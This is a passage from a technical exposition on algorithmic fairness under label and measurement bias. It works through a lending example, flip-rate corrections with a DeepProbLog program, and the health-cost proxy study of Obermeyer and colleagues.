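| All of group A=1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| All of group A=0 | 60% | 50% | 60% |

Switching everyone's group only reverses the gap, because the employers still discriminate. The switched world is useful for testing a prediction, but it is no fairer as a target for a model.

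### Where the constructions agree

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) explain in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* how the FiND approach meets counterfactual fairness. In the FiND world, switching A changes nothing, so any prediction from that world's features is counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction in the real world is also counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not downstream of A. The work an applicant would have had without discrimination is such a variable.

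However, the lender has to estimate that variable, and the estimate depends on A. An applicant from group A=0 without steady work gets a prediction of 30%. If the same person were in group A=1, they would still lack steady work, but the lender would predict 47% because it could not distinguish them from people whom employers had refused. The practical prediction therefore fails the test that the ideal prediction passes. The same problem affects "warping", in which analysts transform real data to approximate the FiND world. *Privilege Scores* (2025) requires this for every variable downstream of the sensitive attribute, and analysts making any such transformation have to guess what each person lost.

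Counterfactual fairness has a different weakness under label bias, because it limits how A may influence a prediction but does not require the prediction to be right. A does not affect steady work, so any prediction from steady work alone is counterfactually fair, even from a model trained on the biased labels of both groups together. That model would predict 64% for steady workers and 24% for everyone else, while the true rates are 80% and 30%. A lender that used it and approved only applicants above 70% would reject everyone. The hidden-variable world supplies the target that counterfactual fairness lacks.

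Under measurement bias, A has no effect on the outcome, so only the records need changing. Kusner and colleagues give an example with this graph. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that leaves out race and prices by colour alone therefore overcharges them. In a linear model, adding race makes the prediction counterfactually fair, because the model can then discount the part of the preference that is unrelated to aggression.

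### Removing every effect or only the unfair ones

In the strict FiND world, A has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. Leininger and colleagues trace the argument for this to Aristotle's principle of treating equals equally and unequals unequally. Who counts as equal depends on the task and on social norms. Under law and custom, membership of a protected group should not make people unequal, so two people who differ only because of their group are equals, whether that difference arose directly or indirectly.

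An impossibility theorem shows that a model cannot have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equally reliable positive predictions in both groups, unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal rates of good outcomes. The FiND world has equal rates by construction, so these three criteria no longer conflict. There is also no trade-off between fairness and accuracy if accuracy is measured in the FiND world. Leininger and colleagues say that assuming equal rates is justified if differences between the groups in the real world come entirely from past discrimination and faulty data collection.

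That is a strong condition, and it removes the conflict only by assuming away its cause. In the historical bias example, a lender that uses FiND predictions expects 60 of every 100 people in group A=1 to repay, but in the real world only 50 do. Someone has to pay for the other ten loans. A bank or a government may have good reasons to do so, but no fairness metric will show the cost if the analyst calculates all of them in the FiND world.

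The alternative is to remove only the effects that travel along unfair paths. A breast cancer model needs this version, since a world in which sex had no effect on the disease would be useless for deciding whom to screen. Kusner and colleagues allow for such variants, and Leininger and colleagues note that Bothmann and colleagues also define a FiND world that keeps admissible effects, so the disagreement is mostly about which version should be the default. If analysts remove every effect, they don't have to argue about each path, but their predictions will be wrong wherever the group matters for legitimate reasons. This strict version is at least defensible for lending, where most paths run through schools and employers, but not for medicine.

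Even the strict version does not guarantee equal rates. Leininger and colleagues derive Y ⊥ A by assuming that nothing in the graph influences A or shares a cause with it. In the earlier variation on the lending example, removing the direct and indirect effects of A still leaves a three-point gap that comes from age, not from an effect of A. An analyst who wants to remove that gap too has to argue for it separately.

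### A requirement that can leave everyone worse off

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) object to several causal criteria because of the results they produce. They call a policy strongly Pareto dominated if every stakeholder would prefer some other feasible policy.

In the lending example, suppose the lender knows only group and employment, and wants its approvals to be counterfactually fair under historical bias. Someone in group A=0 without steady work would also lack it in group A=1, so people without steady work need the same chance of a loan in both groups. But a third of those in group A=1 would have had steady work in group A=0. To give them the same chance they would have had there, the lender must give steady workers the same chance as everyone else, which means approving loans by lottery.

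With 100 applicants in each group and money for 100 loans, the lottery gives each group 50 loans, and borrowers repay 55 of the 100 on average. The lender could instead lend to all 40 steady workers and 11 other people from group A=1, the disadvantaged group, and to 49 steady workers from group A=0. Group A=1 would then get 51 loans and borrowers would repay about 75 of the 100, so anyone who wants more repayment and more lending to group A=1 would prefer this allocation to the lottery.

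Nilforoshan and colleagues found the same in a simulated pool of 100,000 college applicants, where the college saw only race and test score. To satisfy counterfactual fairness, the college had to admit applicants by lottery. It also had to use a lottery under a narrower rule that prohibited race from affecting test scores through educational opportunity. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection to race, the college would have to admit applicants by age alone.

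They then prove that for almost every distribution of applicants, policies that satisfy such criteria are strongly dominated. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here, which is that exceptions exist but a randomly drawn distribution has zero probability of being one. The theorem covers counterfactual fairness, its path-specific versions and two criteria that compare applicants by what would happen to them if admitted or rejected. One of these two, counterfactual equalised odds, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.

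The proof for that criterion is the easiest to follow. An undominated policy must admit people above some cut-off in each group. Once the college sets one group's cut-off, the requirement of equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate determines the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. The college has nothing left to adjust, so the rates among applicants who would not graduate could be equal only by coincidence, and a slight change in the data would make them unequal.

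The theorem assumes that stakeholders agree on who is worth admitting and rank people within each group the same way, so that they differ only in how much they value diversity. It also assumes that places are limited and that the value of admitting someone varies smoothly, without large clumps of identical applicants. The lending example, with its four types of people, does not meet this last condition, but its lottery is dominated anyway. The lottery result is more fragile than the theorem. If changing race moved every test score by the same constant, the college could satisfy the rule without a lottery, by using cut-offs that differ by that constant.

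One can reply that the theorem's stakeholders care only about results. The better lending policy gives loans to 11 people without steady work in group A=1 and to none in group A=0. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to treat people differently because of their group may prefer the lottery, and the law may forbid such treatment.

Another reply follows from Leininger and colleagues' view that performance should count in the fair world. The theorem counts real graduates, and past discrimination may have reduced their number. But the lottery still does worse in the unbiased lending world, where borrowers would repay 60 of its loans and about 76 of the alternative's.

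The result is a good reason not to impose counterfactual fairness as a strict rule on decisions made from real data, but a much weaker objection to using an unbiased world as a target. A lender that ranked applicants by their chance of repayment in that world would lend to the 100 steady workers, who would repay 80 loans, the most any policy could achieve. Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend stating the desired outcomes, including diversity, and choosing the policy that best achieves them.

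### If the groups differ even without bias

Adriaensen and colleagues normally assume that the unbiased features and outcome are independent of A, and so leave A out of the classifier's inputs. The same assumption can also be used to calculate the amount of bias. In the label bias example, 36% of group A=1 have good labels. If the group's true rate equals the other group's 60%, officers must have rejected 40% of its good borrowers. Without that assumption, the true rate could equally be 45%, with officers rejecting 20% of the good borrowers. A lender that assumed equality when the true rate was 45% would overestimate repayments by 15 per 100 people in the group.

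The assumption can be dropped. Adriaensen and colleagues generated data in which A and Y were related before they added label bias. Their method removed the added bias and kept the original difference, while the methods that aimed at equal rates removed both. But the researchers had set the flip rates themselves and gave them to the method. A lender would have to find these rates, for example by re-examining a sample of old decisions. A team can infer the bias by assuming equality, or it can measure the bias without making that assumption. If it does neither, it cannot work out how much to correct from the approval rates alone.

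### What to put in writing first

A model's code contains answers to the following questions whether or not anyone has discussed them. Before fitting any model, the team should record the answers, who decided on them and why.

- Should the model predict what will happen, or what would happen in the unbiased world? If the latter, who bears the loss when real outcomes fall short?
- When does the unbiased world part from the real one: at birth, at school, when employers hire, or when the loan officer opens the file?
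- Which effects of A does that world lack, and what justifies each one that remains?
- What takes the place of a deleted effect? Everyone could get the advantaged group's probabilities, or an average, or some other value.
- Do the groups have equal rates of good outcomes there? If so, is this a finding about people or a decision to treat them as equals? If not, how large is the difference, and what is the evidence for it?
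- Where will the flip rates come from, and do they depend on the assumption of equality?
- What evidence would make the team change its mind?

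## Correcting label bias

If a lender knows the four flip rates, it can correct label bias with one line of algebra or build the same correction into a model's training. Finding the rates is harder, because the lender cannot work them out from biased labels alone. Sometimes it is easier to look for a better label than to correct the existing one, as researchers found with an algorithm used in American hospitals.

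### The equation and its inverse

Among applicants from one group who all have the same features, let P be the share who would repay. Let n be the group's flip rate from good labels to bad ones, and m its flip rate from bad to good.

An applicant can get a good label in two ways. Either they would repay and the officer leaves the label alone, which has probability (1 − n)P, or they would default and the officer changes the label in their favour, which has probability m(1 − P). The share with good labels is therefore

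recorded rate = (1 − n)P + m(1 − P),

and solving for P gives

P = (recorded rate − m) / (1 − n − m).

In the lending example, n is 0.4 and m is 0 for group A=1, so the correction divides each recorded rate by 0.6:

| Group A=1 | True rate | Recorded rate | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work | 80% | 48% | 80% |
| No steady work | 30% | 18% | 30% |
| Everyone | 60% | 36% | 60% |

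A model that fitted the recorded labels perfectly would predict a 48% chance of repayment for steady workers in this group. At a 50% cut-off, the lender would reject all of them and approve every steady worker in the other group.

As long as n + m is below 1, the correction leaves the ranking within each group unchanged, so *How to be fair?* treats correcting the scores as equivalent to choosing a separate cut-off for each group. In group A=1, a true rate of 50% corresponds to a recorded rate of 30%, so the lender could keep the biased model and approve members of that group who score 30% or higher. But the lender would need to know each applicant's group when deciding, and the law may forbid using that information.

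According to *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), models that outline objects in images tolerate random labelling errors but are sensitive to even modest label bias. The equation also helps to explain this difference. If officers got 10% of all labels wrong, in both directions and in both groups, the recorded rates would be 74% for steady workers and 34% for everyone else, so each rate would stay on its original side of the 50% cut-off. The biased officers instead lower one group's recorded rates, which puts that group's steady workers below the cut-off.

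The inversion fails when n + m = 1. If officers give good labels to 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default, the recorded rate is 30% whatever P is, and the formula divides by zero. When n + m is close to 1, the formula works in principle but magnifies every error in the recorded rate. Even in the lending example, a recorded rate based on 100 steady workers has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which grows to about 8 after the correction. If n + m exceeds 1, people who would repay get good labels less often than people who would default, and the formula still holds but reverses the ranking.

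Wrong flip rates are a more common problem. With n = 0.6, the formula would give steady workers a 120% chance of repaying, which is impossible, so the error is easy to spot. With n = 0.5, it would give a plausible 96%, and the error could go unnoticed.

### Training through a logic program

With many features, few applicants share the same values, so the lender needs a model to estimate P. Adriaensen and colleagues build the equation into the training of a neural network. The network predicts the unbiased label, a short program converts this into a prediction of the recorded label, and training compares that prediction with the actual recorded label. They use DeepProbLog, which extends ProbLog by letting a neural network supply some of the probabilities.

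Adapted to the lending example, their program looks like this:

```
nn(h, Person) :: repays(Person).
0.4 :: marked_down(Person) :- group_1(Person).
0.0 :: marked_up(Person) :- group_1(Person).

good_label(Person) :- repays(Person), \+ marked_down(Person).
good_label(Person) :- \+ repays(Person), marked_up(Person).
```

The sign `::` attaches a probability to a statement, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "not". In the top line, the network h supplies the probability that a person would repay. The next two lines contain the flip rates for group A=1. Group A=0 has no such lines, so its labels never change.

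The last two lines are the rules that produce the recorded label:

- `good_label(Person) :- repays(Person), \+ marked_down(Person).` A person has a good label if they would repay and no officer has marked them down. This has probability P(1 − n).
- `good_label(Person) :- \+ repays(Person), marked_up(Person).` A person also has a good label if they would not repay but an officer has marked them up. This has probability (1 − P)m.

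Nobody can both repay and default, so the two probabilities add up to the recorded rate in the equation above.

Suppose the network currently gives a steady worker in group A=1 a 70% chance of repaying (P = 0.7). The program turns this into a 42% chance of a good label. In the file, 48% of such workers have good labels, so on average the error pushes the network's estimate upwards until 0.6 × P = 0.48, which gives the true rate of 80%. DeepProbLog can pass the error back to the network because it compiles the program into additions and multiplications, which lets it calculate how much a small change in P would change the predicted chance of a good label. That chance changes by 1 − n − m times the change in P, a factor of 0.6 for group A=1 and 1 for group A=0.

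Among steady workers in group A=1, 20% would default and another 32% would repay but have been labeled bad. A steady worker with a bad label is therefore a good borrower with probability 32/52, or 62%. Once the network's predictions match the true rates, each training step treats that worker's record as 62% good and 38% bad. For someone in the same group without steady work, the probability that a bad label is wrong is only 15%.

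After training, the lender discards the program and uses the network alone. If the network does not take A as an input, the lender avoids the separate cut-offs that the algebraic correction requires.

The program is also easy to extend. Another pair of rules can add random mistakes that affect everyone. For photographs of faces, Adriaensen and colleagues use three pairs of rules, because the labelling errors were related to whether the person was smiling, whether the image was blurry and whether the person had high cheekbones. Each pair takes the label produced by the one before it.

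### Why training cannot find the flip rates by itself

It would be convenient to let training find the flip rates along with the classifier. But different combinations can produce exactly the same labels. The lender's file has four recorded rates: 80% and 30% in group A=0, and 48% and 18% in group A=1. All of the following explanations fit them perfectly:

| | True rate, steady work | True rate, no steady work | Flip rates, A=0 | Flip rates, A=1 |
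|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers are unfair to one group | 80% | 30% | n = 0, m = 0 | n = 0.4, m = 0 |
| Officers are too harsh on both groups | 100% | 37.5% | n = 0.2, m = 0 | n = 0.52, m = 0 |
| Steady workers are the worse borrowers, and officers get most labels backwards | 20% | 70% | n = 1, m = 1 | n = 1, m = 0.6 |

Training only measures how well the program predicts recorded labels, so it gives no basis for choosing between the rows. Data from more applicants would not help either, since every row implies the same recorded rates. If the classifier may also use A, a fourth explanation is possible, in which the officers are always right and group A=1 repays less often. Adriaensen and colleagues do not use joint learning because some of its solutions could be biased classifiers. They set the flip rates from background knowledge or from a small sample that has both biased and unbiased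 labels.

The lender can still single out the top row by assuming that the labels in group A=0 are right and that people with the same work repay equally often in both groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that even with fairly weak label bias, the disadvantaged group could be better off if the training data left it out completely. The same assumptions help to explain why. In the lending example, a model trained only on group A=0 learns repayment rates of 80% and 30%, which are right for everyone, and adding biased labels from group A=1 makes the model worse. If other features reveal people's group, the model can also learn to give lower scores to group A=1. The datasets most affected in the study had strong proxies for group membership. Leaving a group out is still risky, because it works only if the features mean the same thing in both groups.

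### When health costs stood in for health needs

In many real cases, label bias comes from a proxy label rather than from flipped labels. The developer trains the model on an available quantity that is supposedly close to the one that matters. The best-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developer trained it to predict each patient's health care costs in the following year.

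For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusual access to a commercial system's inputs, scores and training objective. They also obtained medical records for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The programme automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

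At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it looked fair when judged by its own label, cost. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost would understate their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poverty, difficulty in getting to a doctor, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

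In the label bias graph, health need is Y, cost is Ỹ, and race has an arrow into cost. The flip-rate correction does not carry over easily. Cost is an amount, not a yes or no, and black patients also had different kinds of costs, with less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore tried other labels. They trained three new models in the same way and compared the patients whom each placed in the top 3%:

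| Label used for training | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of label almost doubled the share of black patients, while the models' overall performance changed much less. The same study is often quoted for a larger effect, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of black patients among those selected automatically. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until the marginal patients were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which would not be available when a model makes its prediction, so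 the table is a better guide to what changing the label can achieve.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the programme had picked patients at random within each score band. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within the same bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, without any change to the inputs or the training method.

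The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition is recorded only after someone diagnoses it, and the black patients made fewer outpatient visits than the white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) although they were sicker. The new label may therefore still understate the black patients' needs, but it is much closer to those needs than cost was.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a small sample can reveal a bad proxy in the health cost case. Its measure estimates how many examples a network needs to learn to compress and reconstruct the records of patients with a given label. If that number differs between groups, the label may be selecting different kinds of patients in each. In a sample of 1,024 records, the estimates for black and white patients labelled high-risk differed by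 a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when it was chronic conditions. Groups can also differ because they have different illnesses, so a gap is a reason to examine the label but does not prove that it is biased.

Someone who receives a dataset may not know that a label is a proxy. Under the consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, those who document a dataset should state who chose each label and how they produced it, and should flag proxies, such as cost used as a measure of need.

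### Features that make predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when a model is trained on a proxy label, adding a feature can improve predictions of the proxy but worsen predictions of the true outcome. It can therefore be harmful to give a model every available feature, as developers often do on the theory that useless ones do no harm.

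Their main example is a model that predicts arrests when the court cares about crime. Suppose that people in two neighbourhoods commit six offences each on average. Police detect half of the offences in one neighbourhood and a fifth in the other. Two people, one from each, have two past arrests, which suggests about four past offences in the heavily policed neighbourhood and ten in the other. Suppose also that people's future offending lies halfway between their own past and the average:

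| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Likely past offences | 4 | 10 |
| Expected future offences | 5 | 8 |
| Expected future arrests | 2.5 | 1.6 |

A model trained on arrests would correctly predict more arrests for the person in the heavily policed neighbourhood. A judge who read this as a forecast of crime would rank the two people's risk in the wrong order. If the model did not use neighbourhood as an input, it would at least give them both the same prediction.

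Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule for models in which a feature has a linear effect. Developers should leave the feature out if, among people with the same other features, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. They can calculate the correlation with the proxy from the data, but have to make an assumption about the correlation with the true outcome. The researchers analysed 25,918 felony arrests in one American county and had to simulate future crimes, since nobody observes them all. Whether leaving out the neighbourhood helped depended on how they assumed neighbourhood was related to crime.

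The health cost data included a measure of the true outcome. A model trained on cost with 150 features found fewer patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year than a model trained on cost with only the 128 features that described current health. The smaller model, which omitted past costs and demographic details, also enrolled more black patients at every programme size. The comparison used a synthetic version of the hospital's records, released to protect patients' privacy, so the exact numbers may differ in the original. The result still suggests that a developer who has to use a proxy label can reduce the harm by choosing features carefully.

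*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) argues for keeping the feature and modelling its effect on the label instead. In the arrest example, knowing how heavily police patrol a neighbourhood helps the analyst estimate the number of offences from the number of arrests. The paper shows that such a model can predict better than one that drops the neighbourhood, provided the analyst knows enough about how arrests come about.

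### When flips depend on features

The correction so far relies on the label bias graph's assumption that label flips do not depend on features. *GFLC* (2025) proposes a method for correcting label errors that do depend on features.

Suppose that officers still reject 40% of the good borrowers in group A=1, but that they reject 30% of those with steady work and 80% of those without it. A lender that applies the average rate of 40% to everyone gets these results:

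| Group A=1 | True rate | Flip rate from 1 to 0 | Recorded rate | After correcting with n = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work | 80% | 30% | 56% | 93% |
| No steady work | 30% | 80% | 6% | 10% |
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 36% | 60% |

The overall rate is right and equals the other group's, so comparing group averages would not reveal a problem. But the correction gives too much credit to steady workers and far too little to everyone else, who were the main victims of the officers' bias.

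If the lender knows the separate rates, it can use the same formula with a different n for each type of applicant. In the program, this means replacing the line for `marked_down` with two lines, one for people with steady work and one for people without it. Finding the flip rates is difficult because one two-valued feature doubles how many are needed from four to eight, and each further one doubles it again.

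A model of how the errors arise can keep the number of unknowns small. Mikhaeil and colleagues illustrate this with survey data on diabetes diagnoses. Their model gives each person a hidden level of severity. People have diabetes if their severity exceeds zero, but doctors diagnose them only above a higher threshold, which is higher still for people without health insurance. The chance of a missed diagnosis then varies from person to person, but the analyst only has to set the thresholds. Mikhaeil and colleagues do this using public health research into how common diabetes is. They assume that doctors never diagnose diabetes in someone who does not have it.

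The lender cannot get all of these numbers from the survey alone, for the same reason that it cannot get the flip rates from its own file. When outside knowledge is limited, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values. If the lender believes that officers reject between 30% and 50% of the good borrowers in group A=1, whatever their work, the corrected rate is between 69% and 96% for steady workers and between 26% and 36% for everyone else. The lender would make the same decisions throughout this range if its cut-off were 50%, but with a cut-off of 70% it would need to learn more about its officers before deciding on the steady workers.

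## Correcting measurement bias

Under measurement bias, the lender knows who repaid, but a feature in its data understates a trait in one group. For example, the number of days worked understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave. A woman who has held the same job for the past three years but spent one of them on leave has worked about two thirds as many days as a colleague who took no leave. A man who was unemployed for one of those years has worked the same number of days as she has, though his job history is less stable. To correct the bias, the lender has to interpret the same number of days differently for different applicants.

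*Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023) uses the term "measurement bias" differently, to mean an error in an estimate of discrimination that arises when a proxy such as postcode replaces an unmeasured confounder such as socio-economic status.

### Shifts and noise

A feature can be less accurate for one group because its errors mostly point in one direction or because it has more random error. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) illustrate the first problem with dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. They illustrate the second with the British benefits system Universal Credit, which added up wages over a month that began when a person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month, depending on the date of the claim.

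The lending example contains a pure shift. The table compares it with noise that leaves the total unchanged, for 100 people in group A=1:

| | Accurate file | Shift (the lending example) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady workers listed as not steady | 0 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Others listed as steady | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Total listed as steady | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Repayment among those listed as steady | 80% | 80% | 63% |
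| Repayment among those listed as not steady | 30% | 47% | 55% |

An analyst who compared group averages would notice the shift but not the noise, since 60% of each group would be listed as steady. Yet the noise could do more harm. A lender that considered group membership and approved only applicants with more than a 70% chance of repayment would reject everyone in group A=1, because even a good record in that group would mean only a 63% chance.

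Khani and Liang (2019) prove in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that, in linear models, noise can also affect groups differently when it is equally strong for everyone. The model gives a noisy feature less weight, which pulls predictions towards the overall average. In their example, the outcome equals the true feature, which averages 1 in one group and 4 in the other. Noise lowers the fitted slope from 1 to 8/11, so the gap between the groups' average predictions is about 2.2 instead of 3. The model therefore underestimates the group with the higher average and overestimates the other. In tests on real data, added noise widened the difference in errors between groups for school grades and crime rates, but not for law students' grades, where the groups had similar averages and spreads.

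### Two ways to write the mechanism

The flip rate in the lending example is the probability of a record given the truth: P(X̃=0 | X=1, A=1) = 1/3. To judge an applicant, the lender needs the reverse, the probability of the truth given the record. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(X=1 | X̃=0, A=1) = P(X̃=0 | X=1, A=1) × P(X=1 | A=1) / P(X̃=0 | A=1) = (1/3 × 0.6) / 0.6 = 1/3.

The two probabilities are equal here only by coincidence, because 60% of the group have steady work and the file happens to list 60% as lacking it. With the same flip rate and a different share of steady workers, they come apart:

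| Share who really have steady work | Share listed as not steady | Of these, really steady | Of these, repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 12.5% | 36% |
| 60% | 60% | 33% | 47% |
| 80% | 47% | 57% | 59% |

Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, prefers to estimate the probability of the record given the truth because he considers it more reliable and easier to carry over to a new setting. The flip rate is the probability that the form records a steady worker incorrectly, whereas the reverse probability, of the truth given the record, also depends on who applies. A lender could therefore use the flip rate from another lender with the same form, but not that lender's reverse probabilities.

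Adriaensen and colleagues write their correction for features using the probability of the true value given the recorded value, although they create their synthetic data by flipping true values. Anyone who uses a published flip rate in such a correction has to convert it to that probability first.

The conversion requires the true share of steady workers. The lender cannot observe this share but can calculate it with the same inversion used for labels. The file lists 40% of the group as steady and misses a third of steady workers, so the true share is 0.4 / (1 − 1/3) = 60%.

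Pearl applies this inversion to whole tables. Suppose the lender splits the 100 people in group A=1 by record and repayment. Among those who repaid, the file lists 32 as steady, so there must be 32 / (2/3) = 48 steady workers. Among those who defaulted, it lists 8, so there must be 8 / (2/3) = 12 steady workers.

| Group A=1 | Repaid | Defaulted | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed as steady | 32 | 8 | 80% |
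| Listed as not steady | 28 | 32 | 47% |
| Really steady | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Really not steady | 12 | 28 | 30% |

The lender can thus recover how work affects repayment without finding out who really has steady work. This assumes that, among people with the same actual work status, errors in the file are unrelated to repayment. The assumption fails if, for instance, staff correct the employment field only after someone misses a payment.

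### Averaging over the possible true features

To score an applicant from a biased record, the lender lists the true values that the applicant's features could have. It weights each by its probability given the record and A, and averages the predictions:

P(Y=1 | X̃=x̃, A=a) = Σ P(Y=1 | X=x) × P(X=x | X̃=x̃, A=a),

where the sum runs over the possible true values x. An applicant from group A=1 who is listed as not steady has steady work with probability 1/3, which gives 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.467. In group A=0, the file is always right, so an applicant with the same record gets 0.30.

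Adriaensen and colleagues build this average into training through a logic program, as they do for labels. If several features may be wrong, the program has to average over every combination of their values, so four two-valued features give 16 possible applicants. It corrects each feature separately, using only A and that feature's recorded value.

That shortcut loses information when features are related. Suppose half of steady workers and a tenth of other people have savings, and the file records savings correctly. Of the 60 people in group A=1 listed as not steady, 20 are steady workers, 10 of them with savings, and 40 are not, 4 of them with savings. Among these 60, a person with savings has a 71% chance (10/14) of being a steady worker, and a person without savings has a 22% chance (10/46). A correction based on the employment record alone would give both a 33% chance. The flip rate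 avoids this problem because the form's treatment of maternity leave probably has nothing to do with savings. The lender can combine the flip rate with the joint distribution of all the features and apply Bayes' rule to everything it knows about the applicant.

### Unfair scores from fair labels

A lender might expect that leaving out A would at least prevent its model from treating the groups differently. In the lending example, leaving it out creates a gap that is absent from the outcomes:

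| | Actual repayment | Score without A | Score with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A=0, listed as steady | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A=0, listed as not steady | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| A=1, listed as steady | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A=1, listed as not steady | 47% | 40% | 47% |
| All of group A=0 | 60% | 64% | 60% |
| All of group A=1 | 60% | 56% | 60% |

Without A, the model has to give the same score to everyone listed as not steady. Of 200 applicants, 100 are listed that way, and 40 of those 100 repay, so the score is 40%. This is too high for group A=0 and too low for group A=1.

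Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, call such a gap introduced unfairness. They measure it by how much the gap in average predictions exceeds the gap in average outcomes:

|E(Ŷ | A=1) − E(Ŷ | A=0)| − |E(Y | A=1) − E(Y | A=0)|.

For the model without A, this is 0.08 − 0 = 0.08.

They also show how to read the risk from a causal graph. Their result concerns models trained with a loss, such as squared error, for which the best prediction is the expected outcome. The best possible model can be forced to introduce a gap only if three conditions hold:

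- The model needs a feature that is statistically associated with A.
- A is not itself an input.
- The graph allows A to carry further information about the outcome once the inputs are known.

The measurement bias graph, X → Y, X → X̃ ← A, satisfies the third condition because two arrows point into X̃. Group membership alone does not help predict repayment. But once the lender knows an applicant is listed as not steady, membership of group A=1 makes it more likely that the record is wrong and that the applicant will repay.

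Adding A as an input removes the gap. The best prediction is then E(Y | X̃, A), and its average over a group is E(Y | A), the group's actual average outcome. Kusner and colleagues showed this for the insurer that priced by car colour, and the argument here extends their result to nonlinear models.

The conditions indicate that a problem is possible, not that it is likely. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models that met the conditions, and introduced unfairness was above 0.01 in 16% of them.

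Equal average scores also do not guarantee equal decisions. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender approves everyone listed as steady and nobody else, whether or not the model uses A. It therefore lends to 60% of group A=0 and 40% of group A=1, although both groups repay equally often. With a cut-off of 40%, the model with A approves all of group A=1 but still only 60% of group A=0.

Ashurst and colleagues give a starker example, in which 51% of mathematicians and 49% of statisticians pass a hiring test. Most of the mathematicians are men and most of the statisticians are women, so the pass rates of men and women differ by about one percentage point. A model that must answer yes or no accepts every mathematician and rejects every statistician, which widens the gap between men and women to 60 points. They note that accepting each person with a probability equal to their score would avoid this,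 but a lender that did so would turn down some of its safest applicants at random.

### Which applicants the file gets wrong

The corrected score of 47% is the average chance of repaying among the 60 people in group A=1 who are listed as not steady, but it is wrong for each of them. Twenty have steady work and an 80% chance of repaying, and the other 40 have a 30% chance. The correction raises all 60 scores because nothing in the file distinguishes the 20 from the 40. The new score is still below a cut-off of 50%, so the correction gets none of the 20 misrecorded workers a loan.

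It also creates a new difference in treatment. A person who really lacks steady work gets 47% in group A=1 and 30% in group A=0. Khani and Liang prove that this trade-off is general in their linear setting, where using group membership removes the gap in average error but gives different predictions to people with the same true features.

Ashurst and colleagues describe a similar drawback in an example about a music course. An entrance test wrongly fails 10% of the women with high aptitude and none of the men. Adding sex to the model raises the predicted chance of passing the course from 10% to 14% for women who failed the entrance test, but lowers it from 90.5% to 90.3% for women who passed it.

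Only more information about individuals can resolve this. In the example with savings, the 14 people with savings would get a score of 66% and the other 46 would get 41%, assuming that savings don't help predict repayment once real work is known. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender would approve 10 of the 20 misrecorded workers and 4 people who lack steady work. If it telephoned the employers of all 60 instead, it would find all 20 misrecorded workers, of whom 16 would repay.

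### True or recorded features at decision time

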